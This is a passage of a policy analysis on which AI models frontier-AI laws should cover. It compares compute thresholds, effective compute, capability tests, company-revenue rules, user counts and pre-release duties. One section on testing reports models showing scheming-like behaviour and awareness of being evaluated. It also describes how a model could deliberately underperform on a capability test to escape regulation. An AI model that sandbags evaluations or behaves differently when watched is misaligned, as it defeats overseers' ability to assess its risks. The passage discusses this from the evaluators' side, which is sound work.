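Epoch AI lists 33 models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 that it thinks are probably below it but can't rule out. It calls only nine of the 33 estimates high-precision. For many of the others, it used test scores to estimate how much compute a model of that ability would have needed. On models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It wrongly put two of them above the threshold, estimating 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3 70B, which actually used 6.3 × 10^24, and 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen2.5 72B, which used 7.9 × 10^24.

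Such errors also matter for enforcement. In a study for the European Commission's research service, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest that regulators could use test scores to spot developers who haven't declared a large training run. Near the threshold, an error factor of 2.2 would produce many false alarms, but a model whose scores imply ten times its declared compute would deserve a closer look.

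Many of the models above 10^25 FLOP are old, including GPT-4, Inflection-2 and the first Mistral Large, which are all far behind the models of 2026. This is one reason Erben and colleagues want to raise the European threshold to 10^26. They would use compute only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, since a regulator can properly examine only a limited number. They would respond with other kinds of regulation when an ability spreads to models trained with less compute, and would lower the threshold only as a last resort.

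That advice depends on other kinds of regulation existing. Erben and colleagues say the threshold doesn't have to be perfect because the Commission can designate smaller models. The American states have no such power, so a high threshold leaves a bigger gap in regulation there.

Lowering the threshold far enough to cover small models would bring in a large number of models, nearly all of them harmless. The distilled student took 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP, and fewer than half of them met its standard for notability. The total must be much larger now.

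Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Suppose that each year the largest runs grow fivefold and better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability. A regulator who wants to cover a steady number of leading models must multiply the threshold by five every year, raising it from 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^28 in three years. A regulator who wants to cover every model with a given capability must instead halve it every year, lowering it to 1.25 × 10^25. The two thresholds then differ by a factor of 1,000, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes.

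### A threshold that follows the largest run

A relative threshold settles this choice in favour of the leading models. Erben and colleagues describe one set at a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. With Grok 4's run as the largest, the threshold today would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

A relative threshold keeps the list of models short. In Epoch AI's median scenario, 11 notable models released in 2030 will be trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. By then, 235 models will have exceeded a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP. This comparison makes the relative threshold look a little more selective than it is, because the first figure covers a single year and the second is a running total. But a regulator could carefully examine each of 11 new models a year.

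The cost is that the threshold moves away from small models. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, the gap widens like this:

| Time from now | Threshold in FLOP | Multiple of the overtrained model's compute | Multiple of the distilled student's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 × 10^25 | 70 | 210 |
| 1 year | 2.5 × 10^26 | 350 | 1,000 |
| 2 years | 1.25 × 10^27 | 1,700 | 5,200 |
| 3 years | 6.25 × 10^27 | 8,700 | 26,000 |

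The efficient frontier model, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, would be right at the threshold today and would drop below it as soon as anyone disclosed a larger run, even though it would be just as capable as before. Erben and colleagues list this failure to account for better algorithms as the most serious drawback of the approach.

Tying the threshold to the largest known training run also raises concerns about planning and manipulation. A developer can't be sure which duties will apply to a model if a competitor's announcement can change them halfway through training. A company that disclosed a run of 10^28 FLOP would raise the threshold to 10^27, above every other known model, which would exempt its competitors and its own smaller models from the law. If it kept the run secret, the threshold would stay lower and the law would cover more models. Basing the threshold on the general trend in large runs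 would make it harder for one company to move it.

Regular reviews are a slower way of doing the same thing. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can already update its threshold, though Ansari notes that the Act contains no formula for doing so. Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year. At recent growth rates, the threshold would have to roughly double at each review to keep the number of covered models steady. On balance, Erben and colleagues prefer a permanent expert body that monitors the evidence continuously. Such a body could also notice when compute had stopped being a useful guide.

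### Effective compute

Effective compute is the compute that the methods of a chosen reference year would have needed to match a model's performance. If training the model took C FLOP, and its methods are m times as efficient as the reference methods, then

effective compute = m × C

The law could use one value of m for all models trained in the same year. Suppose methods have doubled in efficiency every year since October 2023, when the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP was set. A model trained in late 2026 then has an m of 8. Multiplying by 8 raises the efficient frontier model from 5 × 10^25 FLOP to 4 × 10^26. It also raises the large compute-optimal model from 1.9 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26, if its developer trained it this year with current methods. Both then exceed the threshold. GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, predates October 2023, so it keeps an m of 1 and stays below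 the threshold.

For new models, this is the same as cutting the threshold to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. It improves on a plain cut by leaving out models trained with older methods, which Erben and colleagues would otherwise exclude by adding a cut-off date to the law. The distilled student reaches only 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, because a single yearly multiplier is based on average progress and the student's gain comes from its teacher.

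For the threshold to cover the student model, the regulator would need a separate m for each model. In principle, the regulator could find m by testing the model, looking up how much compute a reference model would need for the same score, and dividing that by C. In practice, m depends on the test. If the efficient frontier model is 6 times as efficient as the reference on science questions but only 1.5 times as efficient on programming, its effective compute is 3 × 10^26 by the science test, which is above the American threshold, and 7.5 × 10^25 by the programming test, which is below it.

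Estimating effective compute from the loss instead of a test score avoids having to choose a test, but it magnifies small errors. The corrected loss formula gives a loss of about 1.880 for a compute-optimal model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If the measured loss is 1 percent too high, the estimate of effective compute falls to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and if it is 1 percent too low, the estimate rises to about 7 × 10^26. Measuring the loss on different text can change it by more than 1 percent.

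Reasoning training is harder to adjust for. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-4o with o1-high suggests that more pre-training could hardly have produced the same gains. The reference method might therefore need an enormous amount of compute to match o1-high's scores, or might never match them, in which case m is undefined.

Another approach is to give each kind of operation its own weight. A developer might use 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 10^24 for reasoning training. If each operation of reasoning training counts ten times, the total rises from 1.1 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^25. But nobody knows whether ten is the right weight. Epoch AI and its co-writers from Google DeepMind point out that the value of reasoning training may depend on how good the pre-trained model and the reward model are, so the right weight could differ between models. Distillation also comes in several forms, such as learning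 from multiple teachers or from an earlier version of the same model, and each may need its own weight.

Researchers could measure these effects by training large models with and without each method. Erben and colleagues call this prohibitively expensive at frontier scale, and ask whether regulators could pay for a few such experiments. They also say that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, so any published multiplier would go out of date without warning.

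By comparison, raw compute is easy to measure. For Llama 3.1 405B, the 6ND formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a much more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent. Estimates from hardware and from parameters usually agree within a factor of two. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulation because it doesn't require developers to reveal their designs. But that method doesn't show which operations on a chip belonged to which technique, so a regulator who wanted to weight operations by technique would still have to ask for those confidential details.

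An effective compute figure based on test scores is those scores converted into FLOP, and the conversion adds error. A regulator who has the scores could use them directly.

### What a capability rule must specify

Leading companies already tie their safeguards to capability voluntarily. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal about who should get access to powerful models, describes the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each framework sets capability levels at which the company is to tighten security and controls on use. The companies choose these levels themselves, but a law couldn't leave that choice to the companies it regulates.

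A law would first have to specify who does the testing. The developer knows the model best and can test it throughout training, but has a commercial interest in a low score. A government institute has no such interest and may have access to secret information about real attacks, but it needs skilled staff and, for a closed model, the developer's cooperation. It can download an open-weight model without that cooperation, which is an important advantage with small models, but by then other people will have downloaded the model too.

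The law would also have to specify how much effort testers must put into elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model through methods such as better prompts, software tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts. A model with a 5 percent chance at every task would score over 99 percent if it had 100 attempts at each, so a rule that sets a score without fixing the number of attempts is close to meaningless. Epoch AI also shows that OpenAI's o3 performs much better with tools than without.

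Test scores also vary by chance. AISI used 70 short tasks in its study of open models. With a set of that size, a model that would solve 53 percent of similar tasks in the long run has about a 30 percent chance of scoring below 50 percent. A law that applied from 50 percent would miss nearly a third of such models. Setting the threshold at 40 percent would cut the chance of missing one to under 2 percent, but the law would then cover some weaker models too.

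The score can also be absolute or relative. The European definition is relative, because it covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on Firefox, but it might not meet this definition, because Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. An absolute score would cover it. But as methods improve, more models pass any absolute score, just as more models pass a fixed number of FLOP when spending rises.

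### Government testing in 2026

The United States adopted a voluntary capability trigger in 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests of cyber capabilities and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects military networks, decides whether each model qualifies.

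Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

The order's definition does not depend on compute, so a small model could qualify as easily as a large one. However, the tests cover only cybersecurity, not biological weapons or loss of control. Developers also have to come forward. Big companies have reasons to do so, such as good relations with the government, but the developer of a distilled 8-billion-parameter model may never think to.

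The government didn't publish the resulting framework. In August 2026, The Next Web reported that the framework's tests and threshold were still secret, and argued that it amounted to gatekeeping that companies couldn't evaluate or challenge. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) had warned in June that developers might not know in advance whether a model met the criteria, and that the public would have no chance to comment on them. The firm also expected foreign developers to hesitate before giving a model to an American intelligence agency.

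Governments have good reasons to keep test questions secret. A developer who has the questions can train a model to do well or badly on them, and a detailed test of attack skills may itself help attackers. Those reasons don't apply to the kinds of skill tested, the number of attempts allowed or the threshold score, so a government could publish these and keep only the questions secret.

The European Union has a public legal process for designating a model as posing systemic risk, but it has not published a test score for deciding which models qualify. The European Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Its Joint Research Centre (2025) has published six studies by outside experts on how to classify models, including one on identifying high-impact capabilities. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor (2026),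 a law firm's publication, lists the office's powers, which include ordering a provider to reduce risks, asking it to withdraw a model in serious cases, and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to take a similar approach by having CAISI work with companies to define frontier models by the capabilities that these laws are concerned with, and update the definition as technology advances. This would avoid the trouble that the EPA had with the Clean Air Act, since Congress would have given CAISI the power to change the definition. CAISI has also recently tested open models from other countries.

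The proposal leaves most of the details to CAISI, including which tests to use and who has to submit a model. The Center wants the definition to follow dangerous capabilities and the category to stay small, but those aims will conflict once many developers can build a model with a given dangerous capability. CAISI would then have to either raise the capability threshold and exempt models as dangerous as those it used to cover, or keep the threshold and let the category grow.

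### Problems with testing

Test results arrive later than a compute estimate. Before the tests are complete, someone could steal the model or the developer could use it internally. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the regulator three to four weeks before a large run starts, when training ends, and when the model is final. The first notice would contain little information about risk, but it would give the regulator time to prepare the tests.

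*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, says that benchmarks go out of date quickly as models reach the top scores, and that there is no common approach to them. It accepts compute as the more practical measure for now but still asks for a capability-based alternative, which suggests that some lobbyists would like both.

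Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tested several models for scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. AiNews' *OpenAI and Apollo Research Tackle AI Scheming with New Evaluations* reports that o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 all showed behaviour consistent with scheming. A new training method reduced covert actions by a factor of up to 30, but the researchers warned that the models' awareness of being tested could distort the results. Epoch AI thinks o4-mini was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so models below the thresholds may have the problem too.

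These experiments concerned conduct, and misbehaving less when watched is different from hiding a skill. But a model that deliberately did badly on a cybersecurity test would avoid setting off a capability trigger. Testers can make this harder by fine-tuning a copy of the model on similar tasks before they test it. Compute has the advantage that a count of operations doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

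Fine-tuning after the test is harder to deal with. A tested model may be harmless until someone trains it further, and that training will rarely trigger legal duties. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes a draft European rule under which a company that modified a model would take on the duties for systemic risk if the modification used more than a third of 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office knew of no modification that large. The attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried on their filtered models used about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, nearly 300,000 times less than the draft threshold. Testers of open-weight models would therefore have to fine-tune the models themselves, as an attacker would, and judge the result.

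### Cheap screening first

A regulator can reduce the cost of testing every model, which is the usual objection to doing so, by starting with automated tests and saving careful, expert-run tests for the models that do well. Experts are scarce, and AISI's simulated company networks, for example, take specialists to build and interpret. Epoch AI and its co-authors suggest combining compute with both automated and expert-run tests.

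The first stage could cost roughly $3,000 per model, assuming the screen has 1,000 tasks, with ten attempts at each and 20,000 tokens per attempt. That is 200 million tokens at the price Moonshot charged for Kimi K3 at launch. Screening all 324 models that Epoch AI had found above 10^23 FLOP would cost about $1 million at that price, and less in practice, since most of them are much cheaper to run than K3. Writing and maintaining good tasks would cost more than running them.

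Suppose that 10 of the 324 models are dangerous, and that the screen flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the others. It flags 9 dangerous models and about 31 harmless ones. The experts then examine about 40 models instead of 324, and the regulator misses one dangerous model. These rates are invented, but they show that a fairly crude screen can make a low threshold practical. Supporters make the same argument for using compute as a first filter, with a second filter behind it.

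Screening would work best for cybersecurity, where a computer can check the results, and much less well for biology, where written questions don't test laboratory skill. In biology, the regulator would probably have to flag any model with strong general knowledge of the subject and accept many false alarms.

### The triggers applied to the four examples

Suppose thorough tests find that the efficient frontier model, the large compute-optimal model, and the student distilled from it can give serious help with a cyberattack, but the overtrained model can't. The table shows how each trigger would apply to these four models.

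| Trigger | Large compute-optimal model | Overtrained model | Distilled student | Efficient frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | Misses | Rightly leaves out | Misses | Misses |
| 10^25 FLOP | Catches | Rightly leaves out | Misses | Catches |
| 2 × 10^23 FLOP | Catches | Covers needlessly | Catches | Catches |
| A tenth of the largest known run | Misses | Rightly leaves out | Misses | On the line, then misses |
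| Effective compute above 10^26, with m = 8 for all | Catches | Rightly leaves out | Misses | Catches |
| Voluntary capability test | Catches if submitted | Rightly leaves out | Catches if submitted | Catches if submitted |
| Compulsory screening above 10^23 FLOP, then full tests | Catches | Tests, then releases | Catches unless the screen fails | Catches |

If the large model also turned out to be harmless, the 10^25 FLOP threshold and the effective compute rule would both cover it needlessly, which would be a small mistake for a first filter. The student model is harder to handle, because a threshold of 2 × 10^23 FLOP catches it but also covers hundreds of harmless models, and the other compute rules miss it.

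Compulsory screening does best on these examples, but it works only if the regulator knows a model exists. The regulator can learn of open-weight models when their developers publish them. A company that keeps its student private, and sells access to it or uses it internally, would have to report a training run that took less than three weeks on a thousand A100s running at 50 percent of their rated speed. Many more organisations can afford a run of that size than a frontier model, and few of them have dealt with an AI regulator.

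## Triggers based on the developer, the users and the release

Lawmakers can also decide whom to cover without judging each model separately. They can base coverage on the company that trains the models, the number of people who use them, or whether the developer publishes the parameters. A regulator can often establish these facts more easily than it can measure a model's abilities.

### Revenue and spending

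Under the American state laws, a developer's heaviest duties depend on its revenue as well as on training compute. A California State Assembly committee added the revenue test to SB 53 to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups", and first set it at $100 million a year. The final figure was $500 million, which an Assembly analysis treats as part of a much narrower, lighter approach than SB 1047's.

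New York's original RAISE Act applied its main duties to companies that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to a note by the law firm Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Another law firm's note, Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), explains that most AI developers did not yet have significant revenue. The March 2026 amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test.

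Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts, but a revenue test can take effect late. The state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue jumps from $100 million to $2 billion during 2027 does not become a large developer until 2028. A laboratory that spends $2 billion on research does not meet the revenue test while it has no sales. A spending test would include that laboratory, although companies could more easily dispute which costs count as AI research.

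The July text of the FRONTIER Act required both. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, defines a "large" developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Only very large developers would have to hire an independent organisation to assess their safety measures continuously. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests a simpler test, which covers developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

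All these rules keep the 10^26 threshold and add a condition about the company. Because a developer must meet both conditions, the second can only reduce the number of regulated developers. It spares small firms some work but can't bring in a model that the compute threshold misses.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would base the trigger on the company. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current year. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

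One example is o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. It outperformed many frontier models in programming and mathematics, but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A trigger based on the developer would have covered it because OpenAI developed it.

A law that examines models one by one can also overlook dangers that don't come from a single model. A company may guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it. It may run hundreds of small models as one system. Or it may own a skilled agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it, so that the serious risk comes from using the two together.

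Counting compute for each model is also becoming harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether operations count twice when a run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier copy, and whether a model should count as covered if a covered model designed its architecture. A company's total yearly spending includes failed runs, teacher models and experiments, so a regulator using that total would not have to assign each of them to a particular model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), which still counts compute by model, recommends including teacher models and abandoned versions because developers could otherwise leave much of their work out of the count.

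Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug maker can do little to make a drug riskier once it has left the factory. The comparison with banks suits closed models, because the provider can change the model or its safeguards at any time. An open-weight model is more like a drug, since nothing the developer does later affects the copies people have already downloaded.

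A company might try to escape a spending test by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators can already treat related firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the split would be easy to notice. Both arguments are convincing for companies of that size.

If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, Ball and Ramakrishnan would still regulate the largest developers, whose models would pose risks of their own, but they say they have no very good answer for everyone else. A second company-based regime could work if only a few other firms built such models. Otherwise, governments might consider controlling who may possess or use powerful models, but such controls would threaten personal liberty and might not work. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about large investments in protecting critical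 infrastructure.

How much this gap matters depends on who trains the dangerous small models. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, one of the small models that found the FreeBSD flaw, so a company trigger would cover it. The trigger would almost certainly not cover Liquid AI, a much smaller company, however capable its models became.

### Anthropic's proposal and Sacks's objection

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a test that combines a lower compute threshold with the size of the company. Its Advanced AI Framework would cover a developer that meets both of these conditions:

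- It develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The "or" in the second condition means that it also covers a laboratory that spends heavily before it has any revenue. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

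In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates found it too weak. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft let evaluators certify themselves and required the Commerce Department to go to court before blocking a model. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

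David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought the draft covered too much. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he also argued that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the compute of leading models, and that rich companies can absorb the cost of regulation more easily than small ones.

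He is right about the effect of a 10^25 FLOP threshold by itself. An Nvidia H100 running at 40 percent of its rated speed needs about 7 million hours to perform that many operations. At an assumed $2 an hour, the run costs $14 million, which many start-ups could afford. He is also right about fixed costs. If complying with the law costs $5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but 25 percent for one with $20 million.

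However, the conditions in the June framework exempt small firms. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget could train five models above 10^25 FLOP in a year without becoming a covered developer. EconoTimes' account of Sacks's argument doesn't mention the revenue or spending conditions. His objection is weak against the framework Anthropic published, though it would be strong against a bill that used the compute threshold alone.

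The objection has some force over time. If the start-up's revenue triples every year, it passes $500 million in three years. It is no longer small by then, but many ordinary software companies may eventually earn that much from AI products too. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would offset only a few percent of growth a year, so keeping the list short would depend on the agency's annual reviews. Some firms might also limit their growth to stay just below a threshold, as banks did at $10 billion in assets. Covered companies might pass some of their costs on to the small firms that buy their services.

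Sacks's comparison with 10^27 FLOP is less persuasive, because a threshold close to that would leave out frontier models. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in September 2026 used about half of 10^27 FLOP, and Anthropic says most of its models this year used less than 10^26.

The table shows how the tests apply to a laboratory that has no revenue, spends $2 billion a year on AI research, and has trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

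| Law or proposal | Compute condition | Company condition for the main duties | The laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Outside |
| FRONTIER Act, July text, large developers | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Outside |
| ARI | At least 10^26 | $100 million in training costs in the past year | Outside |
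| Anthropic | Above 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million or $1 billion a year in research | Covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | None | $1 billion a year in research | Covered |

### A large company's small models

A law can cover a company without covering most of its models. In AGORA's archived text of SB 53, a large developer's safety framework and risk assessments concern only its frontier models. A company with one frontier model and a distilled student model would have to assess only the frontier model. Similarly, the July text of the FRONTIER Act let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's frontier model in an emergency, but not its smaller models.

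Under Anthropic's framework, a covered developer would publish a risk report every six months on all the models it serves to outside users and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. The report would therefore cover a small student model if customers could use it.

Other duties in the framework apply to "covered models", which its scope section doesn't define, so it is unclear whether an independent evaluator would have to examine the student. It is also unclear whether a company "serves" a model that it only publishes for download, though the same passage also refers to the models a developer "deploys", which is a broader term.

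Legislators could remove the doubt by requiring a covered developer to screen every general-purpose model before release, regardless of training compute. If an automated screen costs about $3,000, as estimated earlier, a company with 20 models would spend about $60,000. That is negligible for a company with $500 million in revenue, though careful tests of flagged models could cost far more.

### Small firms, foreign developers and modified models

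A small firm has few duties under any of these rules. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a federal draft called the Great American AI Act includes a revenue minimum in its basic definition of a frontier developer. Firms with revenue of $50 million or less would therefore be exempt from even the basic report and incident reporting that California requires.

New York's deleted distillation clause might not have covered small firms either. According to Skadden, it applied only to distillation that cost more than $5 million in computing. Training the 8-billion-parameter student takes about 430,000 chip-hours on A100s running at half their rated speed, which costs about $850,000 at $2 an hour. The clause would have covered the student only if the cost of running the teacher also counted, which would bring the total to about $15 million.

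The main difficulty with regulating foreign developers is enforcement. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. California's sets no explicit territorial limit, though Cooley notes that the state's courts generally presume that its laws don't apply elsewhere. The EU AI Act covers any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever the provider is based. But a foreign laboratory that publishes a model can ignore a fine if it has no customers or property within the regulator's reach.

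People who modify someone else's model mostly fall outside the American laws. In New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain a frontier model to check whether the law applies to them.

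The wording of California's SB 53 suggests that someone who fine-tunes a published model usually won't count as a frontier developer. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Fine-tuning with 10^20 FLOP uses a millionth of that. The modified model is still a frontier model if the original training run exceeded the threshold, but the law probably makes nobody responsible for the new version.

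Legislators could impose duties on the companies that host modified models or rent out chips. CSIS points out that SB 1047 would have regulated computing providers and auditors as well as developers, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate only developers. Hosts are much easier to find than the people who modify models, but no host is involved when someone shares a model file directly.

### Numbers of users

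The EU AI Act already treats reach as a sign of systemic risk. Annex XIII lists the criteria the European Commission considers when it designates a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. One is whether the model has a high impact on the European market because of its reach, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. Another is the number of registered end users. Unlike the compute presumption, neither figure automatically makes a model subject to the systemic-risk duties.

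The number of users is a good measure of how much damage a faulty model could do. If thousands of companies rely on one model to write software or answer customers, a hidden flaw could disrupt all of them at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that an attack on a widely used system can cause enormous harm even if the model has no catastrophic abilities.

User counts are a poor measure of the risk that someone will use a model to build a weapon. That takes only one user, and attackers have good reason to pick an obscure model with weak safeguards over a popular one whose provider watches for abuse. User counts would track this risk better if attackers chose models at random. If one person in ten million wanted to build a weapon, a service with 100 million users would then have about ten such people, and a model with 10,000 users would probably have none.

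Open-weight models have no registered users unless a company also offers them as a service. Download counts are a poor substitute for user counts. They can be thousands too high if a business downloads the same file every time it starts a new server, and too low if someone downloads it once and passes copies to a hundred people. Cloud companies could report how many customers run each open model on their machines, but the people who most want to avoid attention can run a small model at home.

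The count also comes too late for an open model. A regulator learns that many people have a model only after they have it.

### Counting inference

A trigger could instead depend on how much work a model does. No existing compute threshold does this, and according to *Beyond Training*, nobody has worked out the details of such a rule. Several researchers have proposed that cloud companies identify their large training customers. The companies could do the same for inference, but this is harder because a provider handles a huge number of small requests, many from automated programs, instead of a few long training jobs.

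Measuring inference in FLOP would repeat the weakness of measuring training in FLOP, since a small model would stay under the threshold for longer than a large model that handled the same amount of text. Suppose a law covered a model once it had used 10^25 FLOP for inference, and two models, with 400 billion and 8 billion parameters, each handled 100 billion tokens a day. The larger model would reach the threshold in about four months, while the smaller would take 17 years.

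A threshold based on token counts would treat the two models equally, but it would still miss a single serious attack. An attack that made a thousand attempts of a million tokens each would use a billion tokens, which the 8-billion-parameter service would process in under 15 minutes. A threshold low enough to catch an attack of that size would cover almost every commercial service. Inference counts are more useful for finding unusual customers within a service than for deciding which models a law should cover.

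Regulators currently have no way to count the tokens generated on private machines. Laptop owners have no duty to report them, and a law requiring reports would intrude on millions of harmless users while relying on attackers to report themselves. Chips could in principle keep a record, but a government would have to require this of ordinary consumer hardware and stop people from using older chips.

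Continuous learning could make it hard to separate training from use. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider models that learn from every task after release. If all that computing counted as training, a weak but popular model could eventually pass any compute threshold.

### Duties at release

A trigger based on publication works better for models that run on private machines, because it applies before users have a copy. Publication is also a clear event with a date. A developer can't recall a published model, so publication is the last point at which a test can prevent harm.

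California already has a narrow rule of this kind. SB 53 defines deployment to include making a frontier model available for copying or modification, so a developer who publishes one must release a transparency report by the same day. But few open models are likely to exceed the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would need 160 trillion pre-training tokens to reach it. By contrast, the EU AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

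Requiring a test before every model is published would be impractical. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, many of them slightly modified copies of others, and screening two million at $3,000 each would cost $6 billion. A law therefore needs a condition that limits which models must be tested.

A minimum parameter count would be a bad choice because it would exempt the models that the most people can run. A low compute threshold works better. At 10^23 FLOP, it would cover both the overtrained model and the distilled student, but not the research models that O'Brien and colleagues trained with 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP each. The law would also have to exempt minor changes to a model that had already passed, which is another reason for testers to fine-tune the original.

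What happens next should depend on what the model can do. A developer could notify the regulator two or three weeks before publication and submit the model for an automated screen. If the model passed, the developer could publish it as planned. If the screen and then a fuller test found dangerous abilities, the developer could offer the model only as a monitored service, remove the dangerous knowledge and try again, or delay publication. Delay would help mainly in cybersecurity, by giving defenders time to fix flaws.

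Notice before publication would also make emergency powers more useful, since they achieve little if officials first hear of an open model when people are already downloading it. ARI would let senior officials stop a release immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Anthropic's leaked draft would have required the government to persuade a court before blocking a model.

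The American government has intervened in releases without such a law. In June 2026, it effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, which calls this a de facto licensing scheme. Those were closed models from companies that deal with the government regularly, so officials had a chance to act before release. A small developer could publish a model before anyone in government knew about it.

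### Objections to release duties

Open-source developers have objected to duties that nobody can carry out after a model is published. SB 1047 would have required developers to build a "full shutdown" capability into their models, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the requirement provoked debate about its effect on open-source development. A developer can't shut down a copy on someone else's computer, so taken literally, the rule would have effectively banned open weights. Later amendments limited the duty to models under the developer's control. A duty to test before publication avoids this problem.

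The money and time required are a more serious concern for volunteers and universities, which may have no lawyers and little experience with regulators. The compute threshold would exempt many of them, and the government could pay for the screening. New York goes further and exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research. That exemption is reasonable in a law about company frameworks, but it would leave a gap in a release rule, because an attacker can use a university's published model as easily as a company's.

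Researchers also worry about losing access to models they can inspect and modify. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them, because the evidence of additional risk was not yet strong enough. Since then, the evidence has become much stronger for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

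Requiring developers to get approval before release would be harder to defend than requiring them to give notice. Officials could delay a model for political reasons or to protect a favoured company. In the United States, a developer might also challenge the rule under the First Amendment, since courts have treated source code as protected speech in some cases. It is unsettled whether they would treat a model's parameters the same way. Officials would have less room for abuse if the rule set a short fixed deadline, after which the developer could publish unless the regulator presented evidence of danger.

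The strongest practical objection is that foreign developers can ignore the rule. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and an American rule on releases would have little effect on them unless hosting services refused unscreened models. Even then, people could get the files elsewhere. If equally capable foreign models remain available, a strict domestic rule burdens local developers and prevents little harm. The rule is more valuable when a domestic model would be the first open model with a dangerous ability.

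### The four example models and their developers

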